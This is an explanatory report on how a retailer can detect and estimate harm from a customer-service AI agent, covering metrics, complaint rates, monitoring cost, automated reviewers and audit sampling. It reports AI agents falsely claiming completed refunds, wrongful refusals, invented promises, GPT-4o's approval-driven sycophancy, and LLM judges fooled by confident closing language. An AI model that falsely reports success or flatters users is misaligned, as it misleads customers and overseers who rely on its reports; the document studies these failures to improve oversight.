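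An indicator can hide a harm if its total includes many sessions where that harm could not occur. Suppose 4,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly sessions include a refund request, and the agent wrongly refuses 200 of them because of the missing policy page. The agent's success rate is 99.8% over all sessions (99,800 of 100,000) but 95% over refund requests (3,800 of 4,000). Only the first figure meets an objective of 99%. For refund requests, that objective gives an error budget of 40 wrong decisions a month, and the agent has made five times that many.

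Google's examples of failures include slow pages and failed requests, which users tolerate in small numbers. But the retailer owes each of the 200 customers her money even in a month when it stays within its error budget, and a single disclosure of someone's address may need a response however many sessions went well. Indicators therefore suit frequent, small harms, while rare, serious ones need an alert for each event. Google also recommends five or fewer types of indicator for the functions that matter most to customers, so the retailer should not build one for every row.

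Google separates what an indicator should measure from how a company measures it. The retailer wants to know the share of refund requests that receive the decision its policy requires. The nightly program measures this but misses requests that the agent never recorded. Test conversations with known answers would avoid that problem but cover only the situations their writers imagined. The retailer could also ask customers, but they may not know the policy. Each method leaves out different cases, so differences between their results can reveal a gap in one of them.

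Google advises companies to find such gaps by comparing their indicators with support tickets and known outages. Its guide plots the number of tickets each day against the error budget lost that day. The two generally rise together, but the service lost 10% of its budget on one day with only 5 tickets and none on another day with 40 tickets. Google recommends investigating both days. It treats ticket spikes that no indicator reflects as a strong sign that the objectives lack coverage, and says such gaps are normal.

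If the retailer received 40 tickets about refused returns while its refund indicator stayed at 99%, staff would need to read the tickets, because the indicator might be missing wrongful refusals or customers might be objecting to correct ones. More sensitive checks would help only up to a point. Google warns that finding more problems is pointless if the team must constantly respond to unimportant alerts.

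The comparison works only for harms that produce tickets. Two hundred wrongful refusals in a month is fewer than seven a day. Even if a third of the customers complained, the desk would receive about two extra tickets a day, which nobody would notice as a spike. If the customers believed the agent, the number of tickets would not change.

### Customers who disappear

Companies often judge a customer-service agent by its containment rate, the share of sessions that end without a transfer to human staff. They may also report a resolution rate, the share of sessions they count as solved, sometimes only because the customer did not come back within a few days. The coat session counts as contained, and it may also count as resolved if the customer accepts the refusal and never returns. Brinsa (2026) describes this problem with the heading "A customer who disappears looks like a win" in *Your Bot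 Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on customer-service rules that New York City has proposed.

Containment can rise because the service got worse. Suppose 80,000 of the retailer's 100,000 sessions end without a transfer, a containment rate of 80%. The retailer then moves the button for reaching a person into a menu, and 5,000 customers who would have used it give up instead. Containment rises to 85% and staff costs fall, so a manager who sees only those two figures would call the change a success. Attendees at the NIST workshops raised this general problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a statistical regularity to break down once people use it for control.

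A company can leave a problem with its AI service for a long time without solving it, as a case from Hong Kong shows. A typhoon in July kept a customer from using an event voucher, and the company's AI service could not handle a request to change the date. The customer tried the live chat and the hotline but got no reply. A less persistent customer would have left no complaint, but this case reached the Hong Kong Consumer Council. The company then explained that the customer had not made a specific request, so the matter was still with the AI and had never reached staff, according to Báo Mới's *Người tiêu dùng mệt mỏi khi AI chăm sóc khách hàng*.

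A retailer that looks only for repeat chats can count a failed session as solved, because the customer may phone next time instead. *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience* (IT-Online, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 3,566 customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience, though people do not always do what they say in surveys.

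The retailer can make its containment figure more informative by splitting contained sessions by outcome. It can check whether the agent paid a refund or changed an order, and whether the customer made contact again through any channel within two weeks. If the customer later called about the same order, the agent probably did not solve the problem. Sessions with no action and no further contact include both customers who got a simple answer and customers who gave up. The retailer can tell these apart only by reading the sessions or asking the customers.

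### How many harmed customers complain

Official UK figures show that about 58% of consumers' problems with purchases reached the business, a larger share than businesses are often told. *Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) covers problems that caused consumers stress, cost them money or took up their time. Consumers took no action in 22% of cases and contacted the seller or service provider in 75% of the rest. The most common reasons for doing nothing included thinking the problem was not serious enough (27% of those cases) and not expecting to succeed (21%). Younger people and those in financial difficulty were more likely to have problems and less likely to act on them, so complaints under-represent these groups.

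The 58% is probably far too high for the retailer's wrongful refusals. Customers who believe the agent don't know they have a problem, so they won't report one in a survey or to the complaints desk. CTSI, the UK's Chartered Trading Standards Institute, notes in its summary that the survey covers only harm that people knew about or perceived. The coat customer would also count towards the 58% even if she never challenged the agent's answer, because asking the agent for a refund already counts as contacting the seller.

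A rough calculation shows how few harms may be reported to the team that runs the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 200 customers and a quarter of them, 50 people, realise it. If 58% of those complain, the desk receives 29 complaints. If clerks pass on half of these and settle the rest themselves, the team receives about 15 reports for 200 harms. Only the 58% comes from data, and the retailer would have to measure the other shares itself.

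Some customers complain in places where the company does not look. CCMC's *2025 National Customer Rage Study* found that the share of US complainants who posted their problem on social media reached 24% in 2025, and that 43% of those posts received no reply. The retailer should therefore treat social media posts as another business record, although it will often lack an order number to link them to a session.

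### When approval rises and behaviour gets worse

A retailer could instead ask customers to rate each session, but customers can approve of an answer that harms them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

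Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

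OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to block future launches on the basis of testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good.

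The ratings were a particularly weak check because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the update. A model trained to win approval can then do well in an A/B test that measures approval. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, so the ratings were not the only cause. OpenAI's account is good evidence that approval can rise while behaviour gets worse, but it doesn't show how much harm followed, because it doesn't include a count of the people harmed.

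The same mismatch could easily arise at the retailer. A customer will probably give a thumbs-up when the agent falsely promises a refund, and may give a thumbs-down when it correctly refuses one. Adjusting the agent to raise its ratings could therefore lead to more false promises. One attendee at the NIST workshops expected a different bias in pop-up surveys, which people would either ignore or answer only when unhappy.

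### Which harms need detection in real time

Some checks have to run before the agent acts, while others can run later. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that tracks an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or brings in a person. The need for it depends on the stakes (how serious a failure could be), reversibility (how easily someone could undo the action), and the agent's affordances (what its design enables it to do, such as choosing its own sequence of tools or remembering earlier sessions).

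The retailer's agent as a whole scores high on the first two criteria. It can read personal data, which Partnership on AI lists as high stakes, and it can start financial transactions, which are on the list of irreversible actions. Applying the criteria to the whole agent would therefore call for real-time checks on every session, even when a customer only asks about opening hours. The retailer will get more use from the criteria if it applies them to each action separately.

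Disclosing another customer's address is serious and irreversible, so the check has to run after the model requests a record and before the software returns it. A nightly review would come too late. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

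False promises also justify checking messages before they go out. Partnership on AI counts statements that can create legal liability as high stakes, and sent messages as irreversible. The retailer can send a correction the next day, but by then the customer may have spent money because of the promise. Only some replies mention a refund, a price or a deadline, so the retailer can hold those for a second or two while software compares them with the policy, and send the rest at once.

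A wrongly refused refund can usually wait for the nightly comparison. The retailer can pay the $80 the next morning with an apology, so long as an employee is responsible for contacting the customer. Money paid to a thief is much harder to recover, so the retailer should check large refunds in advance but doesn't need to do the same for large refusals.

The retailer can also reduce the need for monitoring by limiting what the agent can do. If the software lets the agent open only the logged-in customer's record, the agent cannot disclose another customer's record by opening the wrong one. Some people argue that companies should rely on such limits instead of monitoring. Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at Partnership on AI, and Nguyen answer that companies that rely on limits assume they can predict the failures, whereas monitoring exists for failures they cannot predict. That is only partly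 right, because someone also has to predict a particular harm before setting up an alert for it. Staff who read sessions without a fixed list of faults are more likely to find something new.

### Privacy and cost

Joining records creates its own privacy risk. A file that links a customer's conversation, purchases, address and complaints reveals more than any of them alone, and a leak would do more damage. Removing names does not fully solve this. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify the user. Srikumar and Nguyen want companies to build privacy into the log format from the start, by deciding what the logs contain, who can open them and how long to keep them.

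The objection is much weaker for some checks than for others. To find wrongful refusals, the nightly program needs an order number, two dates, a decision and a reason, but no conversation text. The disclosure check needs two customer numbers. Only the check on promises and the reviews by staff need the customer's own words, so the retailer can restrict access to those words and still run the other checks.

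The retailer should use the delay column in the table to decide how long to keep the text of conversations. If it deletes all conversations after 30 days, it will have nothing to examine when a legal claim arrives six months later. Keeping everything for years would put every customer's privacy at risk for the sake of a few disputes. The retailer could limit longer storage to conversations in which the agent made a promise about money or quoted a deadline.

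Cost is a harder problem to solve. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent, which is already expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical to log every model call and reasoning step at scale, and they write that companies currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets when they should base it on risk. Staff are also expensive, and too many alerts exhaust them. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

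Their remedy is to monitor high-risk work more heavily and to run simple checks before intensive ones. Anthropic did this with its classifiers, programs that look for policy violations in a model's outputs. It ran a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what that check flagged, which cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%. Those classifiers look for misuse, not wrongful refusals, but the retailer can arrange its checks the same way. Comparing dates and customer numbers takes little computation, even for 100,000 sessions. If the comparisons flagged 2% of sessions, staff could read those 2,000 in about 100 hours a month at three minutes each, compared with 5,000 hours for every session. They would still miss any harm that the simple checks don't cover, unless they also read some of the other 98,000 sessions.

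## How well can automated reviewers find harm in an agent's work?

The retailer's staff cannot read 100,000 sessions a month, but software can. An automated reviewer is a program that examines traces and labels the ones that may contain harm. It can be a fixed rule, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or an LLM judge. In published tests, rules and classifiers did well on the kinds of failure they were built for. LLM judges ranged from excellent to useless, depending on the information and instructions they were given. In one small test on kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated, the reviewer caught none.

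### Setting up a reviewer

The company first decides whether the reviewer reads every trace, a random sample, or only those that a cheaper check has flagged. It also decides how much of each trace to include. Even the whole trace isn't enough to reveal the mistake in the coat session, because the purchase date, the 30-day policy and the refusal are consistent with one another. The reviewer would need its own copy of the returns rules, as the nightly program does.

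An automated reviewer asked "Did the agent handle this well?" can reward politeness. It is more useful to ask whether the attached policy entitled the customer to a refund and whether she got one. The reviewer also needs to be able to answer that the question does not apply, because most sessions involve no refund. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) had people check automated labels on agents' traces. Labels for whether an agent had verified its work were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Adeniji and colleagues recommend reporting each label with its evidence and a note on whether the question applied.

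Finally, someone has to receive the reviewer's verdict. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An LLM judge scored test conversations on the agent's understanding of the customer's intent, its brand voice and its personalisation. The judge could also add a note about a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or order confirmation. The judge had no category for such problems and scored 113 of them under brand voice.

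A separate pass-or-fail check decided which conversations counted as failures, and it passed all 220. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or failed a fixed test, and it did not use the judge's scores or notes. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but this check flagged none. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the judge's notes were right, and their test conversations deliberately over-represented difficult cases. Even so, a retailer could easily repeat the mistake by filing a note such as "may have used the wrong deadline" under tone of voice.

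### Rules, classifiers and LLM judges compared

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared rules and judges on a simulated refund desk. A script handled 100 requests correctly. A program then made 300 faulty runs by inserting one fault into each, such as skipping the eligibility check or adding a false promise to the reply. Eight fixed rules caught every case of four fault types and none of the other two types, which no rule covered.

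A small LLM judge (14 billion parameters), told to check each step, caught all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. However, it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence about a voucher. In one run, the agent falsely told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, but the judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. An even smaller model had a recall of 99%, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its flags were useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones.

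Inserted faults may also be easier to find than ones that occur naturally. When Mohammadi let a language model run the refund desk, fixed checks found faults in 13 of 60 sessions. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13.

Classifiers learn from examples which words or tool calls tend to accompany a failure. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations to test them on false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the database shows it hasn't. The agent claimed success in nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks. In telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result, it did so in 3% of failed tasks.

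Advani scored each reviewer by how often it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%. A classifier based on words and word pairs scored about 83% on tasks it had not seen in training, and the best LLM judge scored 64%. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence that the task was done. They rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success. If the retailer adjusted its agent to score higher with such a judge, the agent might start announcing refunds it had never made.

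Advani's most striking comparison is biased against the judges. When each reviewer flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect reviewer that flagged 10% of the judge's set could find only about 22% of its false successes. The ranking scores don't depend on how common false successes are, so they are better evidence in the classifier's favor.

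Half of the conversations the classifier flagged at that rate were false alarms. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and used it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to 70% or less. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the score rose to roughly 80%, but a retailer can supply such examples only for harms it has already found.

The table gives approximate times from these two studies:

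| Reviewer | What it can find | What it misses | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Conditions that staff can write as a comparison, such as a refund larger than the order | Anything without a rule, and most meaning in free text | Negligible |
| Trained classifier | Wording or tool calls that resemble labelled cases | Kinds of harm absent from its examples | 1 millisecond |
| LLM judge | Meaning, such as a promise in unusual words | Anything outside the text it receives, and some things in it | 4 to 10 seconds |

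The classifier would need about two minutes to review 100,000 sessions. The judge would need 110 to 290 hours of processing, although it could review many sessions at once. In Mohammadi's test, asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the time without a measurable gain, because the judge mostly missed the same cases each time.

### Why a conversation cannot show that the refund arrived

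Suppose two of the retailer's sessions contain the same messages and end with "Your $80 refund is on its way." In one, the payment system has created a refund, but in the other, the agent never called the refund tool. A judge that reads only the messages is therefore equally likely to flag either session. If it flags 40% of such replies, it will catch 40% of the missing refunds and wrongly flag 40% of the real ones.

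Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

*paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching clean runs flagged*

A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in the four types that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero, even though the 76% alone might have suggested that it could detect faults.

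With the tool results, the judge could check whether the agent called the refund tool and what the tool returned. But "success" from a payment system may mean only that it accepted the request, and a payment can still fail days later, so the retailer has to check its payment records. An LLM can extract the promise of $80 from the conversation, and a fixed rule can then search the records for a completed $80 payment to that customer. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) also proposes replacing LLM judges with fixed tests, which check what an agent searched for, fetched, cited and had permission to open.

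### How often LLM judges are wrong

Mobile agents carry out tasks in a phone's apps by tapping and typing for the user. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had people label 931 attempts as successes or failures. They then tested six judging methods with five language models, and the combinations misjudged between 9% and 24% of attempts. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of attempts on average before they discussed the rest, so the human labels were imperfect too. A simple judge that looked at evenly spaced screenshots generally did as well as more elaborate ones.

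The choice of model also affected whether the judges tended to reject successes or accept failures. Wang and colleagues examined attempts that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, the judges rejected a completed task in 30 of the 48 such attempts. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, they accepted a failure in 71 of the 78. At the retailer, rejecting completed tasks would waste reviewers' time, while accepting failures would cost customers money.

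The judges built on Qwen most often accepted tasks that the agent had only partly finished, or in which it had broken a condition the user set, such as that the car park be the nearest one. They also accepted screens that looked right but held the wrong answer. A similar judge might pass a session in which the agent refunded one of two returned items, or gave store credit when the customer had asked for her money back.

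Long conversations are also harder to review. The judge at the coffee brand could catch problems visible in a single reply, such as the wrong language, but did poorly on problems that depended on earlier messages. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, a reviewer has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart.

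*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested six judges on whether agents chose the right tools and used them correctly. On hard requests without a reference answer, every judge levelled off at 77% to 82% accuracy, regardless of model size. A structured scoring guide improved agreement with the reference verdicts by up to 6.5 percentage points, but supplying the right answer sometimes reduced it.

Many of the judges in these studies ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. But even an accurate judge raises many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's 100,000 sessions are harmful, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the harmful sessions and 90% of the harmless ones. It would flag 900 harmful sessions and 9,900 harmless ones. If each flag took three minutes to check, staff would spend 540 hours a month on them, and more than nine out of ten would be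 false. The mobile benchmark doesn't show this problem because about half of its attempts were failures.

### Turning past incidents into a reviewer

In June, Wu had reported that a person reading the personal assistant's output found most of its silent failures. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, published in October, describes an attempt to automate part of that reading. The reviewer, called the observer, looks for fail-plausible output such as the invented platform crisis. It first applies five fixed rules, which react to:

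- error codes and other system messages in text meant for the user
- blog or social media claims presented with phrases such as "research shows"
- exact phrases from earlier fabrications
- claims that two unrelated things are essentially the same, without a label for the strength of the evidence
- repeated filler, or headings with nothing under them

If a rule fires, the text goes to an LLM judge. The judge checks whether the source material supports the text's claims, whether anyone asked for the answer, whether the text presents system messages as news, and whether it has any real content. The judge must quote its evidence verbatim. A program then searches the text for each quotation and discards any it cannot find. If none remain, the verdict becomes "clean".

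Requiring quotations stops the judge from inventing evidence, but the judge can still misunderstand a genuine quotation. Wu also accepts that the requirement will make the judge miss some failures. It would suit the retailer's false promises, which the judge can quote, better than the coat refusal, where the decisive evidence is a policy missing from the trace.

Wu tested the five rules without the judge. They caught 6 of 6 known patterns, raised 0 false alarms on 4 sound outputs, and caught 0 of 4 new patterns. Their success on the known patterns is unsurprising, since Wu wrote the rules from those same incidents. When Wu switched off the rule responsible for each catch, the failure went undetected, so each of those rules was needed. The lack of false alarms is weak evidence, because a reviewer that wrongly flagged half of all sound outputs would still pass all four one time in sixteen.

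One of the new patterns was a made-up conference acceptance, which contained no error code or familiar phrase. Wu hopes the LLM judge may catch such cases, but by default it runs only after a rule has fired, so it would have received none of the four. This keeps model costs down, but to look for unfamiliar failures, Wu would have to send the judge some output that triggered no rule.

The observer could not have caught most past failures, because they left no content for it to read. Of 24 labelled incidents, 3 left content that it could read and 5 did so in part. The other 16 left none, for example because a program had died or the operating system had blocked it. A retailer's reviewer would likewise miss an outage that stopped customers from starting a session.

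### Trial operation and an undefined result

Wu first ran the observer in shadow mode, where it examined live output and recorded its verdicts but could not change scores or send alerts. On the first run, the rule against repeated filler wrongly flagged star ratings, which about ten sources legitimately repeated. With alerts on, the rule would have caused false alarms every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the observer then ran for 26 days without recording a verdict.

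Before reading the results of this trial, Wu had set three conditions for letting the observer's verdicts count: no recurring false alarm was left to fix, the cost was sustainable, and the observer had either caught a real failure or produced no verdicts at all. The observer met all three. A monitor that could never detect anything would also have met them, so the trial could show that the observer was safe to switch on but not that it worked.

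Wu then planned 14 days of live operation. The rules excluded one day because the observer's mode was missing from that day's record, and another was lost because the computer was off. On the remaining 12 days the observer gave no verdicts. Precision is the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct:

*precision = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)*

Wu reports live precision, the share of alarms that were correct, as undefined because the observer raised no alarms in the 12 days, which makes the calculation zero divided by zero. Reporting 100% precision because there were no false alarms would be misleading, since a monitor that was switched off would also raise none. Recall is also unknown, because Wu could not tell whether there was nothing to catch or the observer had missed it.

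Wu fixed the rules for counting days and verdicts on 31 July, five days after live operation began but before reading the live results, and promised to publish the result even if it was empty. Wu and Claude built the observer and also judged its performance, and people in that position can easily find reasons to leave out a bad day or describe silence as success. The excluded day was the observer's first live day, which Wu calls the most tempting one to include. Setting rules before reading the data makes such choices harder, but it does not make a weak test stronger.

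By 5 October the observer had completed 56 more live days without issuing a verdict. During that time, on 18 August, the assistant's owner noticed that a nightly digest it had written contained two false labels about how reliable the digest's sources were. None of the five rules could have caught them, and Wu added a sixth the same day.

### Failures of the reviewer itself

The observer had ten silent failures of its own by the end of the study. For five days it looked in the wrong place and scanned three disabled jobs while its log recorded success. In another case it received only the first 2,000 characters of a document, which stopped mid-word, and reported that the document had been cut short. Its own tests added false failure records to the live history for about two months.

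Two of the failures concerned the switch from trial to live operation. The program that started the observer never loaded the file containing the setting for live operation, so turning that setting on would have changed nothing. Wu found this by checking the setting before using it. On the first live day, the software added the observer's verdicts only after it had prepared the material for scoring, so, contrary to the report, they could not affect the score.

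People found all ten by reading the observer's reports sceptically, auditing its code and checking its data. The observer's normal operation exposed none of them, although one of its comments gave the owner a clue to the first. The retailer should plan for this kind of checking when it buys or builds a reviewer. For instance, it could put a wrongful refusal into a test session every week and confirm that the alert reaches the returns team.

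### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

The largest published measurements of rare harm concern chat assistants, which mainly produce text, rather than agents that issue refunds or change orders. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to do.

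The researchers defined four levels for each kind: none, mild, moderate and severe. Distortion of beliefs was mild if the assistant left a minor factual error uncorrected, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest.

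Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers found signs that beliefs had become distorted in 0.048%. They think this is probably a lower bound, because people who later regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average.

Sharma and colleagues checked the grading against human labels, and over 95% of grades fell within one level of the human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The first filter kept almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so it lost at least a tenth of the cases the researchers most wanted to find.

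Small grading errors matter a great deal at such low rates. If the model wrongly graded 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes the same warning about its own figures. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so the same harm can look seven times rarer if a company counts messages instead of people. OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the assistant's responses were desirable, so their agreement doesn't show how accurately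 OpenAI identified users in distress.

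## How can an organisation estimate the harm it misses?

A company cannot calculate harm coverage from its incident records, because they leave out the harms that nobody noticed. Suppose the retailer's monitoring detected 500 harmful sessions last month. Its records would be the same whether it missed 10 others, which would make coverage 98%, or 4,500, which would make it 10%.

A harm must meet several conditions before it is recorded, so collecting more reports doesn't solve the problem of missed harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six for public databases of AI incidents. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that an AI system caused it, a record must survive, and the record must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition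 of an incident. If 70% of the remaining harms met each condition in turn, only 12% would reach the database. Sudden, dramatic harm to an English speaker who complains loudly gets through far more often than slow or scattered harm, so the recorded cases are a poor guide to what the missing ones are like.

An organisation can estimate the harm it missed by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions, correcting an LLM judge's count for the judge's known errors, comparing two sources of reports, or planting known faults and counting how many its monitoring detects.

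### Reading sessions that nobody flagged

Suppose monitoring flags 2,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly sessions. Staff read random samples from both groups and scale up what they find:

| | Sessions | Sessions read | Harms found | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Unflagged** | 98,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 490 |

*harm coverage = harms in flagged sessions ÷ harms in all sessions = 500 ÷ 990 = 51%*

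Harm is fifty times rarer in unflagged sessions than in flagged ones, but there are so many unflagged sessions that they contain about half of the harm. At three minutes a session, the reading takes 70 hours.

The 51% is a rough figure because it depends on five sessions, and another random sample might easily have contained two or ten. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for this kind of luck, runs from about 160 to 1,140 missed harms, which puts coverage between 30% and 76%. This range includes only the uncertainty from the unflagged sample, and the flagged sample adds a little more.

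Precision depends mainly on how many harms the readers find and hardly at all on the share of sessions they read. If staff read 4,000 unflagged sessions, which would take 200 hours, and found 20 harms, the range for coverage would narrow to between 40% and 63%. A company with a hundred times as many sessions could read the same number and get the same precision. The retailer could also read 1,000 sessions a month and combine the results, as long as the agent and the monitoring didn't change much in the meantime.

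An audit that finds no harm can still put an upper limit on the harm rate. If a share *p* of sessions is harmful, the chance that *n* random sessions are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 sessions without a harm, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, which still allows for up to 294 missed harms a month. To lower that limit to 10, staff would have to read about 29,000 sessions and find no harm. A random audit is therefore unsuitable for a rare and serious harm, such as a single disclosure of someone's address.

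Staff can find more harms in the same time by reading a larger share of the risky sessions. Suppose there are 98,000 unflagged sessions, and staff class 8,000 of them as risky because the agent refused a refund or changed an order. Staff read 500 of the risky sessions and find 25 harms, and read 1,000 of the other 90,000 and find 1. Each risky session they read represents 16 sessions, and each ordinary one represents 90, so the estimate is 25 × 16 + 1 × 90 = 490 harms. An analyst who forgot these weights and applied the rate of 26 harms in 1,500 sessions to all 98,000 would report about 1,700.

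The 25 harms found in the risky sessions give a fairly good estimate of the total there, between about 260 and 580. Only one harm was found in the ordinary sessions, so their total could be anywhere from 2 to 500. Weighting the sample towards risky sessions improves the estimate for harms the retailer already expects but does little for the rest, so the retailer should still sample more than a few ordinary sessions.

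These estimates assume that the readers judge sessions correctly. If they overlooked half the harms in the unflagged sample, the retailer would have missed 980, and coverage would be 34%. When harm is this rare, false alarms are just as damaging. A reader who wrongly called 1 in 200 harmless sessions harmful would report five harms in 1,000 sessions even if there were none. A second person should check all five, which takes a quarter of an hour, and re-read some of the sessions that the first reader passed.

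The sample must also be random in practice. If the retailer deletes some conversations early, or an employee skips the long ones, those conversations have no chance of being selected, and the estimate doesn't cover them.

### What US hospitals missed

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a similar design to test whether American hospitals know about the harm they cause. Investigators from the office of the US health department's inspector general started from patients rather than the hospitals' own reports. They randomly sampled 780 people who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans.

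The investigators then reviewed the patients' records in two stages. They first picked out cases where nurses saw signs of harm in the records, where a diagnosis had appeared after admission, or where the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. Doctors then read these 420 cases and identified 302 harms from medical care, of which 174 were temporary. Finally, the investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained these harms.

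Hospitals gave information on 293 of the harms and had captured only 40 of them (14%), although all 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, so serious harm was no easier to catch.

The main reason events went unreported was that staff did not think of them as reportable, which hospital administrators said of 62% of all the events. Often nobody had made a visible mistake, or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but had not reported this time. Reporting them would have raised the share captured to only 38%. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 harms related to catheters, which are common. Administrators at 34 hospitals told the investigators that they wanted staff to report all harm, but none of those hospitals kept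 a list of events that staff had to report.

The 14% may be somewhat too low because HHS OIG asked about events that were two years old, and some hospitals may have lost the records or been reluctant to release them. On the other hand, the doctors could identify only harm that left signs in the medical record, so the true number of harms may have been higher than 302.

A follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, examined whether hospitals had captured harm to patients discharged in October 2018. The 770 patients sampled had suffered 299 harms, and hospitals gave answers for 266 of those harms. Of the 266, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the investigators could not establish what had happened with the other 16%.

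Some of the rise from 14% to 35% may come from counting more channels rather than from improvement. The first study covered incident reporting systems, and the second also covered other surveillance systems. According to Fierce Healthcare, reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%.

The reasons events were missed had hardly changed. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and severe events were still no more likely to be captured than temporary ones. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that hospitals also used different definitions, so one might record an event that another ignored.

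Authorities outside the hospitals learned of even fewer harms. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and that the hospitals reported 5. The mandatory reports therefore covered 5 of the 266 harms.

The percentages should not be applied to AI agents. No employee watches the retailer's sessions as a nurse watches a patient, so staff reports could be even rarer. But the retailer can run a new check over every stored trace in minutes, which costs far less than having doctors read medical charts.

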